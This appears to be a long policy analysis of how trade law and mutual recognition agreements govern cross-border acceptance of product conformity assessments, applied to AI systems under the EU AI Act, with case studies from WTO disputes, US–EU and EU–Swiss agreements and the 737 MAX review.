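Courts and regulators in each country mostly decide for themselves how much weight to give a developer's tests. Governments have given up a little of that freedom in trade treaties, because repeated testing can keep foreign goods out as effectively as a tariff. The main treaty is the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), one of the founding agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU, South Korea, China and the United States are all WTO members, so the treaty binds the government of every place where the lender operates. In its preamble, members recognise that international systems of conformity assessment can help trade, and say they want to keep testing procedures from creating unnecessary obstacles to it.

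### What counts as a conformity assessment

The agreement covers technical regulations, standards and conformity assessment procedures. A technical regulation sets mandatory requirements for a product or how it is made. A standard contains similar requirements, but a recognised body has approved it and compliance is voluntary. A conformity assessment procedure is any procedure for determining, directly or indirectly, whether a product meets a technical regulation or standard, such as testing, inspection, certification or registration.

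The WTO's Appellate Body treats a measure as a technical regulation if it applies to an identifiable product, sets characteristics for that product and is mandatory. 고 (2026), in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* ("Legal challenges that the EU AI Act poses for the implementation of the WTO TBT Agreement"), concludes that the EU AI Act fits this definition because it requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control data quality and document the system. 고 is an official in South Korea's trade ministry and writes in a personal capacity. The EU notified its draft Act to the WTO as a technical regulation in 2021. If that classification is right, the Act's conformity assessments must follow the TBT Agreement.

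A developer's own safety evaluation is usually not a conformity assessment in this sense. Anthropic's refusal tests compare a model's answers with Anthropic's own view of what is harmful, which is neither a law nor a standard from a recognised body. Evaluations under the EU's rules for the most powerful models come closer. Those rules require the developer to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but they don't set a score the model must reach. A promise between governments to accept each other's conformity assessments therefore covers very little of what developers report in system cards.

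### How firm the duties are

Suppose a Korean company makes a terminal with a built-in scoring model for bank branches. It wants to sell the terminal in a country where a laboratory must first check that such terminals reject no more than 1% of sound applicants.

Article 5.1.1 requires the importing government to give the Korean company access to this check on terms no less favourable than those for domestic suppliers, or suppliers from any other country, "in a comparable situation". For example, if the laboratory visits domestic factories, it can't refuse to visit Korean ones without a good reason.

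Article 5.1.2 of the TBT Agreement forbids procedures stricter than necessary to give the importing country adequate confidence that a product complies, taking account of the risks if it doesn't. If the rule limits a terminal's wrong rejections to 1%, about 300 trials without a wrong rejection would show with 95% confidence that the terminal complies. If wrong rejections do serious harm, the government could reasonably demand 99% confidence, which takes about 460 trials. It would struggle to justify demanding 30,000 clean trials, which would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a hundredth of the limit.

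Article 6.1 requires governments to ensure, "whenever possible", that their authorities accept the results of other countries' testing procedures, even if those procedures differ from their own. This applies only if governments are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives an equivalent assurance of conformity. They may first want to consult about the competence of the foreign laboratories, and they may limit acceptance to laboratories that the exporting government has designated. Accreditation, in which a specialist body checks a laboratory against international guides, counts as a sign of competence.

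The foreign laboratory must still test the product against the importing country's requirements. If the Korean laboratory checked only that the terminal could explain its scores, Article 6.1 would not help the company, because the importing country's rule is about wrong rejections. The company would have to rely on Article 2.7, which concerns foreign rules rather than foreign tests. It asks a government to give "positive consideration" to accepting another country's regulations as equivalent if those regulations adequately fulfil the objectives of the government's own.

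Article 6.3 is the weakest of these provisions. It encourages governments to be willing to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks, and a government that refuses every request has probably not breached it.

| Provision | What it asks of the importing government | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5.1.1 | Give foreign suppliers equal access to assessment in comparable situations | Firm duty |
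| Article 5.1.2 | Make procedures no stricter than adequate confidence requires | Firm duty, but "adequate" leaves room for judgement |
| Article 6.1 | Accept foreign test results whenever possible | Duty that applies only if the government is satisfied that the assurance is equivalent |
| Article 2.7 | Consider accepting foreign rules as equivalent | Duty to consider, but not to accept |
| Article 6.3 | Be willing to negotiate recognition agreements | Encouragement |

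These duties apply most directly to central governments. National governments must also take the reasonable measures available to them to ensure that local governments, including US states and cities, comply. If Colorado set up a testing scheme that shut out foreign laboratories, the complaint would therefore go to the US federal government.

### The 2024 guidelines

The TBT Committee, where governments discuss the agreement, adopted guidelines on conformity assessment in March 2024. According to ILAC's *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment*, the guidelines are meant to help regulators choose and design procedures that verify compliance without creating unnecessary obstacles to trade. They also note the value of accreditation and of the international arrangements under which accreditation bodies recognise one another. ANAB (2024), an American accreditation body, says the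 guidelines took three years of work and quotes a passage stating that confidence in assessment bodies can help governments accept results. Both ILAC and ANAB have an interest in promoting accreditation.

The guidelines are voluntary, so they add no duty to accept foreign assessments. Accreditation shows that a laboratory works competently and follows its methods. That resolves only part of the lender's question, because a competent laboratory can still run a bias test made up entirely of applications in fluent English.

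The WTO's TBT committee matters more as a place to raise complaints. At its March 2026 meeting, members held sessions to mark two years of the verification guidelines and discussed 70 trade concerns, 18 of them new, according to Business and Maritime West Africa's *WTO TBT Members Mark Two Years of Verification Guidelines, Discuss Trade Concerns* (2026). In 2022, China used the committee to object to the draft AI Act's requirement that training and test data be "free of errors and complete". According to 고, China thought this was unrealistic for machine learning and asked the EU to delete or clarify it. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". European critics had made similar objections, so the change can't be attributed to China alone.

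### Russia's refusal of Belarusian certificates

In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, the WTO ruled on Russia's refusal to accept certificates issued abroad. Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan belonged to a customs union with a common technical regulation for railway equipment. Ukrainian manufacturers had obtained certificates under this regulation from the certification body in Belarus. *Russia* (2018), the report of the WTO panel that first heard the case, describes three letters from Russia's railway agency between January 2015 and August 2016. The agency told companies that these certificates were not valid in Russia because the regulation covered only products made inside the customs union.

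Russia agreed before the panel that the regulation contained no such condition, and said instead that the real problem was that Belarus had certified the products without certificates for their components. The panel found no evidence for this, and the letters didn't mention components. Ukraine pointed out that one of the products was a solid-rolled wheel, which has no components.

Ukraine relied partly on Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement, which forbids discrimination in technical regulations. The panel held that this article did not apply. Russia had applied the common requirements to Ukrainian wagons but refused to accept proof that the wagons met them, which is a matter of conformity assessment.

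Ukraine won under two articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's basic treaty on goods. Article I:1 requires a member to extend any advantage it gives to one country's products immediately and unconditionally to like products from all other members. Article III:4 requires it to treat imports no less favourably than like domestic products. The panel imagined two products that were identical except that one was made in Ukraine and the other in Kazakhstan, each certified in Belarus on the application of a company registered there. Russia would let the Kazakh product run on its railways but not the Ukrainian one. The panel reached the same result when it compared the Ukrainian product with a Russian one. Ukraine didn't have to prove that it had lost sales, because these articles protect the opportunity to compete.

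The ruling would matter for AI products that need an outside assessor, as some biometric systems do in the EU. If a German assessor certified two identical face-recognition gates under the AI Act, and another EU country refused the certificate for the American-made gate only because of its origin, that country would be doing what Russia did. The ruling doesn't stop a government from refusing a certificate because the test was poor. The panel also made no finding on whether refusing the certificates breached Articles 5.1.1 and 5.1.2, and the case was not decided on Article 6.1, so the duty to accept foreign results "whenever possible" remained untested.

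### Inspectors who could not travel

Russia had also issued 14 instructions suspending certificates that its own certification body had granted to five Ukrainian producers because, it said, its staff could not safely travel to Ukraine for the required inspections. The panel accepted this. It considered the situation in Ukraine between April 2014 and December 2016 not comparable to that in other countries, so Russia could treat Ukrainian suppliers differently under Article 5.1.1.

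The Appellate Body disagreed with the panel in the WTO's *Russia* (2020). Whether situations are comparable depends on factors that affect the particular suppliers and the importing country's ability to check their products. The panel had relied too much on general information about security in Ukraine and had not looked closely enough at these producers and where their factories were.

The Appellate Body also reversed the panel's finding under Article 5.1.2. Ukraine had suggested off-site inspection as a milder option, which Russian rules allowed in some cases, such as where a producer had no record of faults or complaints. The panel had expected Ukraine to show that each suspended product met these conditions. The Appellate Body held that Ukraine did not have to prove this to show that off-site inspection was reasonably available, but it did not rule that Russia had breached either article.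 Ukraine's lasting success on the suspensions was a finding, which Russia had not appealed, that in 13 of the 14 cases Russia had breached its duty under Article 5.2.2 to give producers the assessment results precisely and completely.

This reasoning would make it hard for a government to reject every AI product from one country because relations are bad or the country's laboratories have a poor reputation. It would have to consider the particular developer and what it can verify about the product. Travel would rarely be an obstacle, because testers can usually reach a model over the internet. The regulator would have a better argument for rejecting a product if it couldn't confirm that the model it tested was the one on sale. GATT also has an exception for essential security interests, which a government might invoke for AI more readily than for railway wheels.

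### A ban on considering Chinese poultry

In the second dispute, a government prevented its own agency from completing an equivalence process. Before a country can export poultry to the United States, the US food-safety inspection service must decide that the country's inspection system is equivalent to the American one. China had applied, and the service was partway through the process when Congress passed Section 727 of the Omnibus Appropriations Act of 2009. USTR's *Certain Measures Affecting Imports of Poultry from China* describes the section as effectively prohibiting any measure that would allow the imports. The section denied the agency money to establish or implement a rule allowing them, whatever the evidence showed.

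China complained in April 2009. According to the panel report, published as the WTO's *United States* (2017), China first relied mainly on general trade rules and raised the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) in case the ban counted as a food-safety measure. The panel decided that it was one. The SPS Agreement requires such measures to be based on a risk assessment and sufficient scientific evidence, and approval procedures to run without undue delay.

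The United States argued that the ban was part of its equivalence process, so the panel should judge it only under the SPS Agreement's article on equivalence. The panel rejected this because a measure that concerns equivalence still has to satisfy the rest of the agreement. It found that Section 727 breached the agreement because the United States had no risk assessment to support it. The ban also discriminated against China by treating it more strictly than other exporters without justification, and it unduly delayed the agency's procedure. The WTO's members adopted the report on 25 October 2010 (WTO, 2010). Section 727 had expired by then, so the panel recommended no change to it.

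The United States lost because its legislature, without a scientific basis, had stopped the agency from completing its review. The panel did not order the United States to accept Chinese inspections as equivalent. A legislature that barred its AI regulator from spending money on reviews of Chinese products would be acting much as the US legislature did.

China would have a weaker case under the TBT Agreement, though. The SPS Agreement requires a government to accept foreign measures as equivalent if the exporter objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importing country's level of protection. Article 2.7 of the TBT Agreement only requires a government to give positive consideration to accepting foreign regulations as equivalent, and the agreement has no general duty to base rules on a risk assessment. China would have to rely on the duty to complete conformity assessments as quickly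 as possible and on the rules against discrimination.

### Whether the agreement reaches AI

The TBT Agreement applies to products, and its annex of definitions explicitly excludes services. Much therefore depends on how a customer gets the model.

A model inside a device is the easiest case. The bank terminal is a physical product, so the rules on testing it, including its software, should fall under the agreement. 고 reaches the same conclusion for AI systems in products such as machinery and medical devices, where the AI Act adds its requirements to the existing product assessment.

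Downloadable weights are harder to classify as a good or a service. If a developer sends them on a disk, the disk is a good, but WTO members have never settled whether the same file becomes a service when the customer downloads it. The case for treating it as a good is that the customer gets the same file either way, keeps it and runs it without further help. The EU's Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but a domestic law can't decide the question for the WTO. Some support for treating it as a service comes from a dispute over Chinese restrictions on foreign publications and music, in which the Appellate Body held that China's commitments on services for distributing sound recordings covered distribution over the internet. That ruling concerned the distribution and not the recording, so it doesn't settle the status of weights.

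Even if weights are goods, their origin may be unclear. The railway case depended on where a wagon was made, which nobody disputed. But an American company might train a model that a Korean firm then fine-tunes and a French firm merges with another model.

A hosted model like the lender's is most naturally a service, because the customer never receives the model. The relevant treaty is then the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), whose rule on recognition is much weaker. Under Article VII, a government "may" recognise qualifications, licences, certifications or requirements met in another country when it authorises or certifies service suppliers. If it does this for one country, it must give others an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar arrangement or to show that theirs should be recognised too. It must not use recognition to discriminate between countries.

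Article VII of the GATS concerns the recognition of service suppliers, as when one country recognises another's architects. A certificate that a company is competent to run AI systems would fit Article VII fairly well, but a result showing that one model snapshot refuses 95% of harmful requests would not. The GATS annex on financial services lets governments recognise each other's prudential rules for banks, but does not require them to.

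| How the customer gets the model | Treaty that probably applies | Must a government accept a foreign assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Built into a device | TBT Agreement | Whenever possible, if it is satisfied that the assurance is equivalent |
| As downloaded weights | Unsettled | As for a device if the file is a good, as for a hosted service if not |
| As a hosted service | GATS | No, but it may, if it gives other countries a fair chance |

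Some products combine these forms. In a dispute over Canadian rules on magazines, the Appellate Body held that a single measure could fall under both the goods and services treaties. If the bank terminal sent its questions to a hosted model, the same rules might fall under the TBT Agreement as they applied to the terminal and under GATS as they applied to the model. 고 worries that governments would then notify the WTO only of the part that concerns goods, so other countries could not review the rules' full effect on trade.

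The lender deals almost entirely in services, since it buys access to a hosted model and sells credit. Of its four jurisdictions, only China has a state examination that the lender might want to replace with a foreign one, and that examination applies to services.

### Products that change after the test

Even where the TBT Agreement clearly applies, it was written for products that stay the same after testing. 고 argues that this creates a dilemma for the AI Act, which requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the EU counts few updates as substantial, old assessments will no longer give adequate confidence in updated systems. If it counts even minor updates, the procedure may be stricter than Article 5.1.2 allows.

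Under Article 5.2.7 of the agreement, when a product's specifications change after its assessment, the new procedure must go no further than needed to establish whether there is still adequate confidence that the product meets the requirements. If a terminal gets a new case, that might mean no new tests of the model it runs. If it gets a new model snapshot, a regulator could justify repeating most of the tests rather than accepting the old results, because a small change to a model can weaken its refusals while its other scores stay the same.

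Two of 고's other objections are less convincing. 고 suggests that the Act's data-quality requirement may be stricter than Article 5.1.2 allows. But that requirement describes what a system must be like, and the railway panel distinguished such requirements from the procedures for checking them, which are what Article 5.1.2 covers. A challenge would fit better under Article 2.2, which forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary. 고 also sees a possible conflict between the duty to protect trade secrets and outside assessors' power to examine a model's parameters. But the Act allows this access only after other reasonable means of verification have failed, and assessors can examine parameters without publishing them.

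### Who can use these rules

The WTO agreements bind governments, and only governments can bring a case at the WTO. If a regulator refused a foreign test report, the lender would have to persuade a government to complain on its behalf. The US law implementing the agreements bars private parties from suing under them, and EU courts generally don't let companies rely on them either.

A successful complaint can also come too late. The WTO set up the railway panel in December 2016, and the appeal ruling came out in February 2020, 38 months later. An AI developer might retire the disputed model in that time. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, days after its members signed the railway ruling. Since then, a losing government has been able to stall a case by appealing, because the Appellate Body can't hear the appeal.

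These rules cover what governments accept as proof that a product meets their requirements. They give a deployer no right to use a developer's evaluation in place of its own, so a bank supervisor would be very unlikely to breach them by requiring every lender, domestic or foreign, to test its own AI assistant.

### When the supplier's word is enough

A government can choose to accept a supplier's declaration of conformity, in which the company that supplies a product states that the product meets the requirements and takes responsibility for that statement. The TBT Committee includes such declarations in its list of ways to help governments accept assessment results, reprinted in a booklet by the WTO (2014). The other approaches are recognition agreements, voluntary arrangements between assessment bodies, accreditation, government designation of laboratories, and one-sided recognition of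 foreign results.

Declarations avoid most of the problems with foreign tests, because the supplier can test wherever it likes and the regulator doesn't have to approve a foreign laboratory. 고 argues that a government may be creating an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it requires a site inspection or a repeated test when a declaration would give the same confidence. The argument is strongest for products that can do little harm, since Article 5.1.2 allows stricter procedures where the risks are greater.

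The AI Act already uses this approach for credit scoring, so a Korean software company could test a scoring tool in Seoul, sign the declaration there and sell the tool to a bank in Paris without a treaty on recognition. The company would need a representative in the EU and would have to test against the EU's requirements.

The upstream developer's results can support such a declaration. Under the international standard for these declarations, ISO (2004), which also covers services, a supplier may cite other parties' assessments, but this does not reduce its own responsibility. The Korean company could cite the developer's tests of the model's resistance to prompt injection, but it would remain responsible for the finished tool. The developer could sign a declaration for its model, but not for a loan assistant that another company built.

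A government that accepts declarations needs a way to catch false ones, and Article 5.3 of the TBT Agreement allows reasonable spot checks within its territory. An inspector can buy a toaster in a shop and test it. To check a loan assistant, the inspector would need access to the live version, with its current instructions and documents, and would also need matched applications in each language applicants use. The inspector could run this check without knowing who trained the model or where the developer tested it.

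## Mutual recognition agreements and why some broke down

A government that accepts suppliers' declarations doesn't have to trust a foreign laboratory. If it wants an outside check, it can negotiate a mutual recognition agreement (MRA), a treaty under which each side accepts certain assessments made by bodies on the other side. The TBT Agreement encourages such treaties but leaves the terms to the governments. Some have worked for decades. But no European laboratory was ever admitted under one part of a US–EU treaty, and Swiss makers of medical devices abruptly lost their easy access to the EU market in May 2021.

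### Four things a country can accept from abroad

The Korean company with the bank terminal wants to sell it in a country where the terminal may wrongly reject at most 1% of sound applicants. That country could accept any of four things from Korea.

| What the country accepts | In the terminal's case | Existing scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | The record of 300 Korean trials, which the importing regulator interprets itself | The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data, for chemicals |
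| A foreign body's assessment | A Korean laboratory's certificate that the terminal meets the importing country's 1% limit | The US–EU agreement of 1998 |
| Foreign rules as equivalent | A certificate that the terminal meets Korea's own rule | The EU–Switzerland agreement |
| Lawful sale abroad | The fact that companies may sell the terminal in Korea | The EU internal market |

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, runs the data scheme. It says participating countries must accept data from chemical tests done in any other participating country if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. Seven non-members, including Brazil, India and South Africa, also take part. The OECD estimates that the scheme saves about €309 million a year, and it also reduces animal testing. Regulators still draw their own conclusions from the data, so one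 can ban a chemical and another can allow it with a warning label after reading the same rat study.

The classic mutual recognition agreement (MRA) covers who may test a product, although people often take "mutual recognition" to mean that a product approved in one country counts as approved in the other. Under the European Community and United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998), each side accepts the results of the other's assessment bodies "in assessing conformity to the importing Party's requirements". Article 4.3 adds that the treaty does not entail accepting the other side's standards or technical regulations. A European laboratory that tests a machine for the American market therefore applies American rules. The manufacturer avoids using a second laboratory but may still have to redesign the machine.

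The EU–Switzerland agreement goes further because the two sides' rules match. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, the agreement sets uniform product requirements in 20 sectors, which make up 76% of Swiss industrial exports to the EU, and manufacturers need only one assessment, in either Switzerland or the EU.

Countries can accept goods that are lawful elsewhere even if their own rules differ. The best-known case is Cassis de Dijon, from 1979. Germany required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, and a French blackcurrant liqueur had less than 20%. The European Court of Justice held that Germany needed an overriding reason, such as public health, to keep out a drink lawfully sold in France. Australia and New Zealand have had a similar arrangement since 1998, though it exempts medicines and some other risky goods.

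### How governments come to trust a foreign laboratory

Mutual recognition usually starts with accreditation. But a regulator in Paris may know as little about the body that accredits laboratories in Seoul as about the laboratories themselves, so accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. Regional groups organise these peer reviews and are themselves evaluated. According to IAAC's *International recognition*, a regional group without recognition cannot take part in the international system or offer its members the benefits.

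Until recently, ILAC ran this system worldwide for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran it for bodies that certify products and management systems. Their merger began with a vote in 2019 and led to the founding of a joint organisation in 2024 (ANAB, *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*). The new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), began full operations on 1 January 2026. One recognition arrangement will cover what the two older ones did (NATA, the Australian accreditation body, *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters*, 2026). The target date for the common mark for certificates is 1 May 2027, according to Global ACI's *Newsletter*.

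The arrangement binds only accreditation bodies, so a regulator can still refuse an accredited result. Peer reviewers also have some reason to be lenient, since their accreditations are worth more if regulators trust the whole network.

Government schemes add their own checks. Each country in the OECD's data scheme has a programme that inspects its laboratories, and the OECD evaluates these programmes on site, as *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* describes. The 1998 US–EU agreement provided for transition periods to build confidence, regular audits by each side's authorities of its own assessment bodies, and joint audits if both sides agreed.

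That agreement also has detailed rules for when trust runs out:

- When one side proposes a new assessment body, the other has 60 days to confirm or oppose it.
- Either side can challenge a listed body in writing, with reasons. If two committees fail to settle the matter within ten days each, the challenger can have the body suspended.
- Results from before a suspension remain valid unless a regulator rejects them for reasons such as safety.
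- A regulator can take a dangerous product off the market at once, and must explain this to the other side within 15 days.

A challenger can remove a doubtful laboratory from the list in about 20 days, but adding a laboratory can take much longer because the joint committee that makes the list decides by unanimous consent.

### Electrical safety and medicines in the US–EU agreement

The 1998 agreement had annexes for telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational craft, medicines manufacturing and medical devices, but the electrical safety annex never worked.

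The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use electrical equipment tested by laboratories on its approved list. Under the annex, a European government would assess one of its laboratories by OSHA's procedures, including a site visit, and send OSHA the complete file. OSHA would rely on that site visit, and the United States would then accept the laboratory or object.

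The European Commission's *Forslag til Rådets afgørelse om suspension af EU's forpligtelser* (2002), a proposal to suspend the annex, reports that OSHA insisted that under its own regulations only OSHA could assess a laboratory on site. OSHA treated the agreement as only making European laboratories eligible to apply through its normal programme. European laboratories would have had to pay both their own authority and OSHA, while American laboratories faced no double charge in Europe. By October 2002, no European laboratory had gained recognition under the annex, though one German laboratory had gained OSHA's approval through the ordinary procedure.

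The annex failed because the treaty assigned the site visit to European authorities while OSHA's regulations still assigned it to OSHA. The German laboratory's approval suggests that competence was not the main problem, and diverging safety rules can't explain the failure because the annex left the American rules untouched. The Commission was a party to the dispute, and its account probably gives too little weight to OSHA's position. OSHA is responsible for protecting American workers, so it had reason to keep its own inspection, and the annex had not changed the regulation that required one.

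The agreement let either side suspend its obligations under an annex if it lost market access because the other had not met its own. The Commission preferred suspension because termination would have required American consent or ended the whole agreement. Most of the European trade associations it consulted wanted to keep the annex as a basis for wider cooperation. The Commission replied that the annex was giving exporters nothing, while the EU remained bound to recognise American laboratories. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) then suspended the EU's obligations under the annex.

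As an alternative, the EU later asked OSHA to accept suppliers' declarations for some electrical products. OSHA invited comments in October 2008. In December 2010 it refused, calling its existing system reliable and cost-effective, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*. Orgalim (2023), a European industry association, was still asking for a US–EU agreement on machinery and electrical equipment 20 years after the suspension.

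The same treaty worked in telecommunications, where the US regulator, unlike its counterpart in electrical safety, changed its own rules to fit the treaty. In December 1998 the regulator allowed private bodies to certify equipment and provided for European bodies to do so too.

The medicines annex failed at first and was later revived. It covered factory inspections for good manufacturing practice, meaning rules on matters such as cleanliness and record-keeping. Under it, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European inspectorates would rely on each other's findings. The FDA did not finish assessing the European inspectorates during the transition period, so the annex never took full effect. In 2012 Congress passed a law that let the FDA recognise foreign inspectorates it had found capable, and from 2014 FDA staff observed the EU's own audits of national inspectorates. The two sides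 then replaced the annex, and the new version took effect on 1 November 2017 for eight EU countries. The FDA added the others as it finished assessing them, adding the last of the 28 in July 2019.

The new annex covers only factory inspections. One side's approval of a medicine is still not valid on the other side, and either side can inspect a factory itself when it sees a reason to.

### Swiss medical devices

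Before May 2021 the EU and Switzerland in effect shared a common market for medical devices, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2021). A Swiss company could sell a hip implant in Germany after a single assessment. Because this depended on matching rules, the two sides had to update their mutual recognition agreement whenever the EU changed its law.

The EU's new Medical Devices Regulation began to apply on 26 May 2021. Switzerland had rewritten its rules to match, but the EU refused to update the devices chapter of their mutual recognition agreement without a wider treaty on how Switzerland would follow EU law generally. The EU saw this as a matter of fair competition, since Swiss firms were selling in its single market. *EU-Switzerland* reports that the EU offered a limited change to the agreement on 30 March, with a transition period, but the two sides could not agree.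 The Swiss government abandoned the talks on the wider treaty on the day the regulation began to apply.

From that day, Swiss manufacturers had to meet the same obligations as those in any other non-EU country, such as having a representative in the EU (Chambers, *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland*, 2026). Recognition for diagnostic devices such as blood tests lapsed in May 2022 (McCarty, *Swiss mutual recognition agreement with EU for IVDs lapses*, 2022). Switzerland needed to keep its hospitals supplied, so it continued to admit European devices under a transition period, Swissinfo reported.

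The cause of the breakdown was political. The competence of Swiss assessors doesn't seem to have been in dispute, and the rules still matched in substance. The agreement's protection against outdated chapters was an update procedure that needed both sides' consent. That works when the rules change and both sides want to continue, but not when one side withholds consent to gain something else.

On 2 March 2026, the EU and Switzerland signed a package that updates the agreement. According to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026), it will take effect only when both sides have completed their procedures, so Swiss devices have not yet regained easy access. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Content of the package Switzerland-EU (Bilaterals III)* explains that the new version adds institutional rules meant to keep the agreement up to date.

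### Aircraft after the 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely on each other under bilateral safety agreements, which resemble MRAs but leave more room for the importing authority to do its own review. The manufacturer's home authority certifies the design. GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes three options for the importing authority. It can accept the certificate without its own review, which suits small changes to a known design. It can do a streamlined validation, which involves minimal technical review and takes 15 to 45 working days under four of the five procedures GAO examined. For new designs or technology, it does a technical validation, which has no deadline, and decides how thorough the review should be.

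The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified it. Two crashes of the aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains why the European review missed this. EASA had concentrated on regulatory differences, new compliance challenges and the main novelties others had pointed out. It closely examined the new engines, the spoilers and the cockpit displays, but no one had adequately presented MCAS to it as novel or critical.

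A second review of this kind adds less safety than it seems to. Suppose the home authority misses 5% of serious defects, and a full foreign review would independently miss 30%. Together they would miss 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5%. Now suppose the foreign reviewers look only at what the home authority's file marks as new or critical, and 80% of the missed defects are in parts that the file treats as routine. The share that gets past both reviews becomes

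0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 5% × 30% = 4.3%.

The foreign review then catches only about one in seven of the defects the home authority missed, whereas a full review would have caught seven in ten. A lender that checks only the risks highlighted in a system card has the same problem.

The American side had failed on both independence and competence. The FAA had let Boeing oversee parts of its own certification, and EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told European politicians in 2019 that delegating the MCAS assessment to Boeing had been a problem (AIN, *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship*, 2019). The US Transportation Department's inspector general criticised weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and processes (Gates, *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, 2021). Congress had already passed a law in December 2020 ordering changes to how the FAA delegates such work (Congressional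 Research Service, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*).

As a safeguard, every authority kept its own power to ground an aircraft and review its design. EASA grounded the MAX before the FAA did, which broke with convention, according to BloombergQuint's *Europe Says 737 Max Won't Fly Until Its Design Review Complete*. EASA then spent more than 20 months on its own assessment. Its engineers found that a wiring fault could push the nose down in a similar way, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. When its pilots flew some of Boeing's failure scenarios in a simulator, the results differed from those in Boeing's documents. The review was not completely independent. For one type of failure, EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

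In January 2021 Ky said that the US–EU agreement had steadily reduced EASA's involvement in FAA-approved projects, and that "we have stopped this trend" (AIN's *EASA To Strengthen Safety Reviews of U.S.-certified Aircraft* (2021)). EASA would also look harder at aircraft from Canada and Brazil, whose authorities had not been the first to certify the MAX.

Twelve of the 14 manufacturers and trade groups that GAO interviewed said that foreign authorities trusted FAA certifications less after the 737 MAX crashes. They reported more requests for data, particularly on how pilots would react in an emergency, and less predictable waits. GAO's sample is small, and the companies have an interest in quicker approvals. They had already complained of growing scrutiny in 2015, and they also blamed diverging regulations, so the crashes explain only part of the change. GAO also found that the authorities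 had only begun the sample audits of each other's work that were meant to maintain confidence.

The newest version of the aircraft, the 737 MAX 10, shows how the system works now. The FAA certified it in October 2026, and the approval triggered new safety requirements across the MAX fleet (Ryan 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). In early December, Canada and the EU were still validating it, and Canada had been flying its own tests. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken 2026) reports that the Canadian authority expects to finish in early 2027 and that the aircraft includes safety features the authority had demanded. EASA had also secured Boeing's agreement to build a better system for detecting faulty sensor data into the MAX 10 and fit it to older MAX aircraft. The second reviews delayed Boeing by months but made the design safer for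 passengers everywhere.

Politics has since begun to threaten these agreements as well. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to decertify new Canadian-made aircraft unless Canada approved several Gulfstream business jets, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026). A threat he made in September had no connection with safety. Associated Press' *Trump threatens Canadian jetmaker Bombardier despite its extensive U.S. footprint* (2026) reports that he threatened to ban sales of aircraft from the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier unless it built them in the United States.

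### What the lasting arrangements have in common

| Arrangement | Shared method or rules | Who checked the foreign assessors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD chemical data | Yes, common test guidelines | Evaluators from the OECD scheme | Working |
| Medicines inspections since 2017 | Similar rules for factories | The FDA and the EU, before recognition | Working |
| Electrical safety annex | No, American rules for the American market | European authorities, whose site visits OSHA would not rely on | Suspended in 2003 |
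| Swiss medical devices | Yes | Authorities that both sides accepted | Lapsed in 2021, new version signed in 2026 |
| Aircraft | Similar rules, with growing differences | Mutual audits, which had barely begun by 2024 | Working, with more duplicate review |

In the arrangements that lasted, regulators could verify that the foreign assessors were competent, and their own law allowed them to rely on the results. They accepted only narrow evidence, such as a study or an inspection report, and still made the decision about the product themselves. Common Criteria members similarly kept their arrangement going by agreeing to accept less. The two US–EU annexes give the clearest evidence, because the medicines annex began to work only after Congress had changed the FDA's powers and the FDA had assessed each inspectorate.

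The Swiss case is a counterexample, because recognition ended even though the two sides had shared rules, assessors they both trusted and regulators who worked together. It differed from the OECD scheme in how much the two sides had agreed to accept. Members of the OECD scheme accept only each other's chemical data, and a member can rewrite its chemicals law without affecting the scheme because the test guidelines stay the same. Switzerland and the EU accepted each other's finished assessments under matching rules, so every change in EU law required a new agreement, which gave the EU leverage in other disputes.

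Recognition doesn't have to be narrow to work, either. The EU internal market accepts more than any of these arrangements, usually without checking a foreign assessor first. But courts enforce its rules. If Germany stops a French liqueur at the border, the importer can go to court, and if the German government loses, it has to let the liqueur in.

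## What recognising AI evaluations across borders would require

The EU's AI Act already provides for foreign assessors. Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 39*, an assessment body outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with the body's country and the body either meets the requirements for European notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*, the provision has applied since 2 August 2025. Under *Recital 127*, which refers to the EU's commitments in the TBT Agreement, the Commission should actively pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose.

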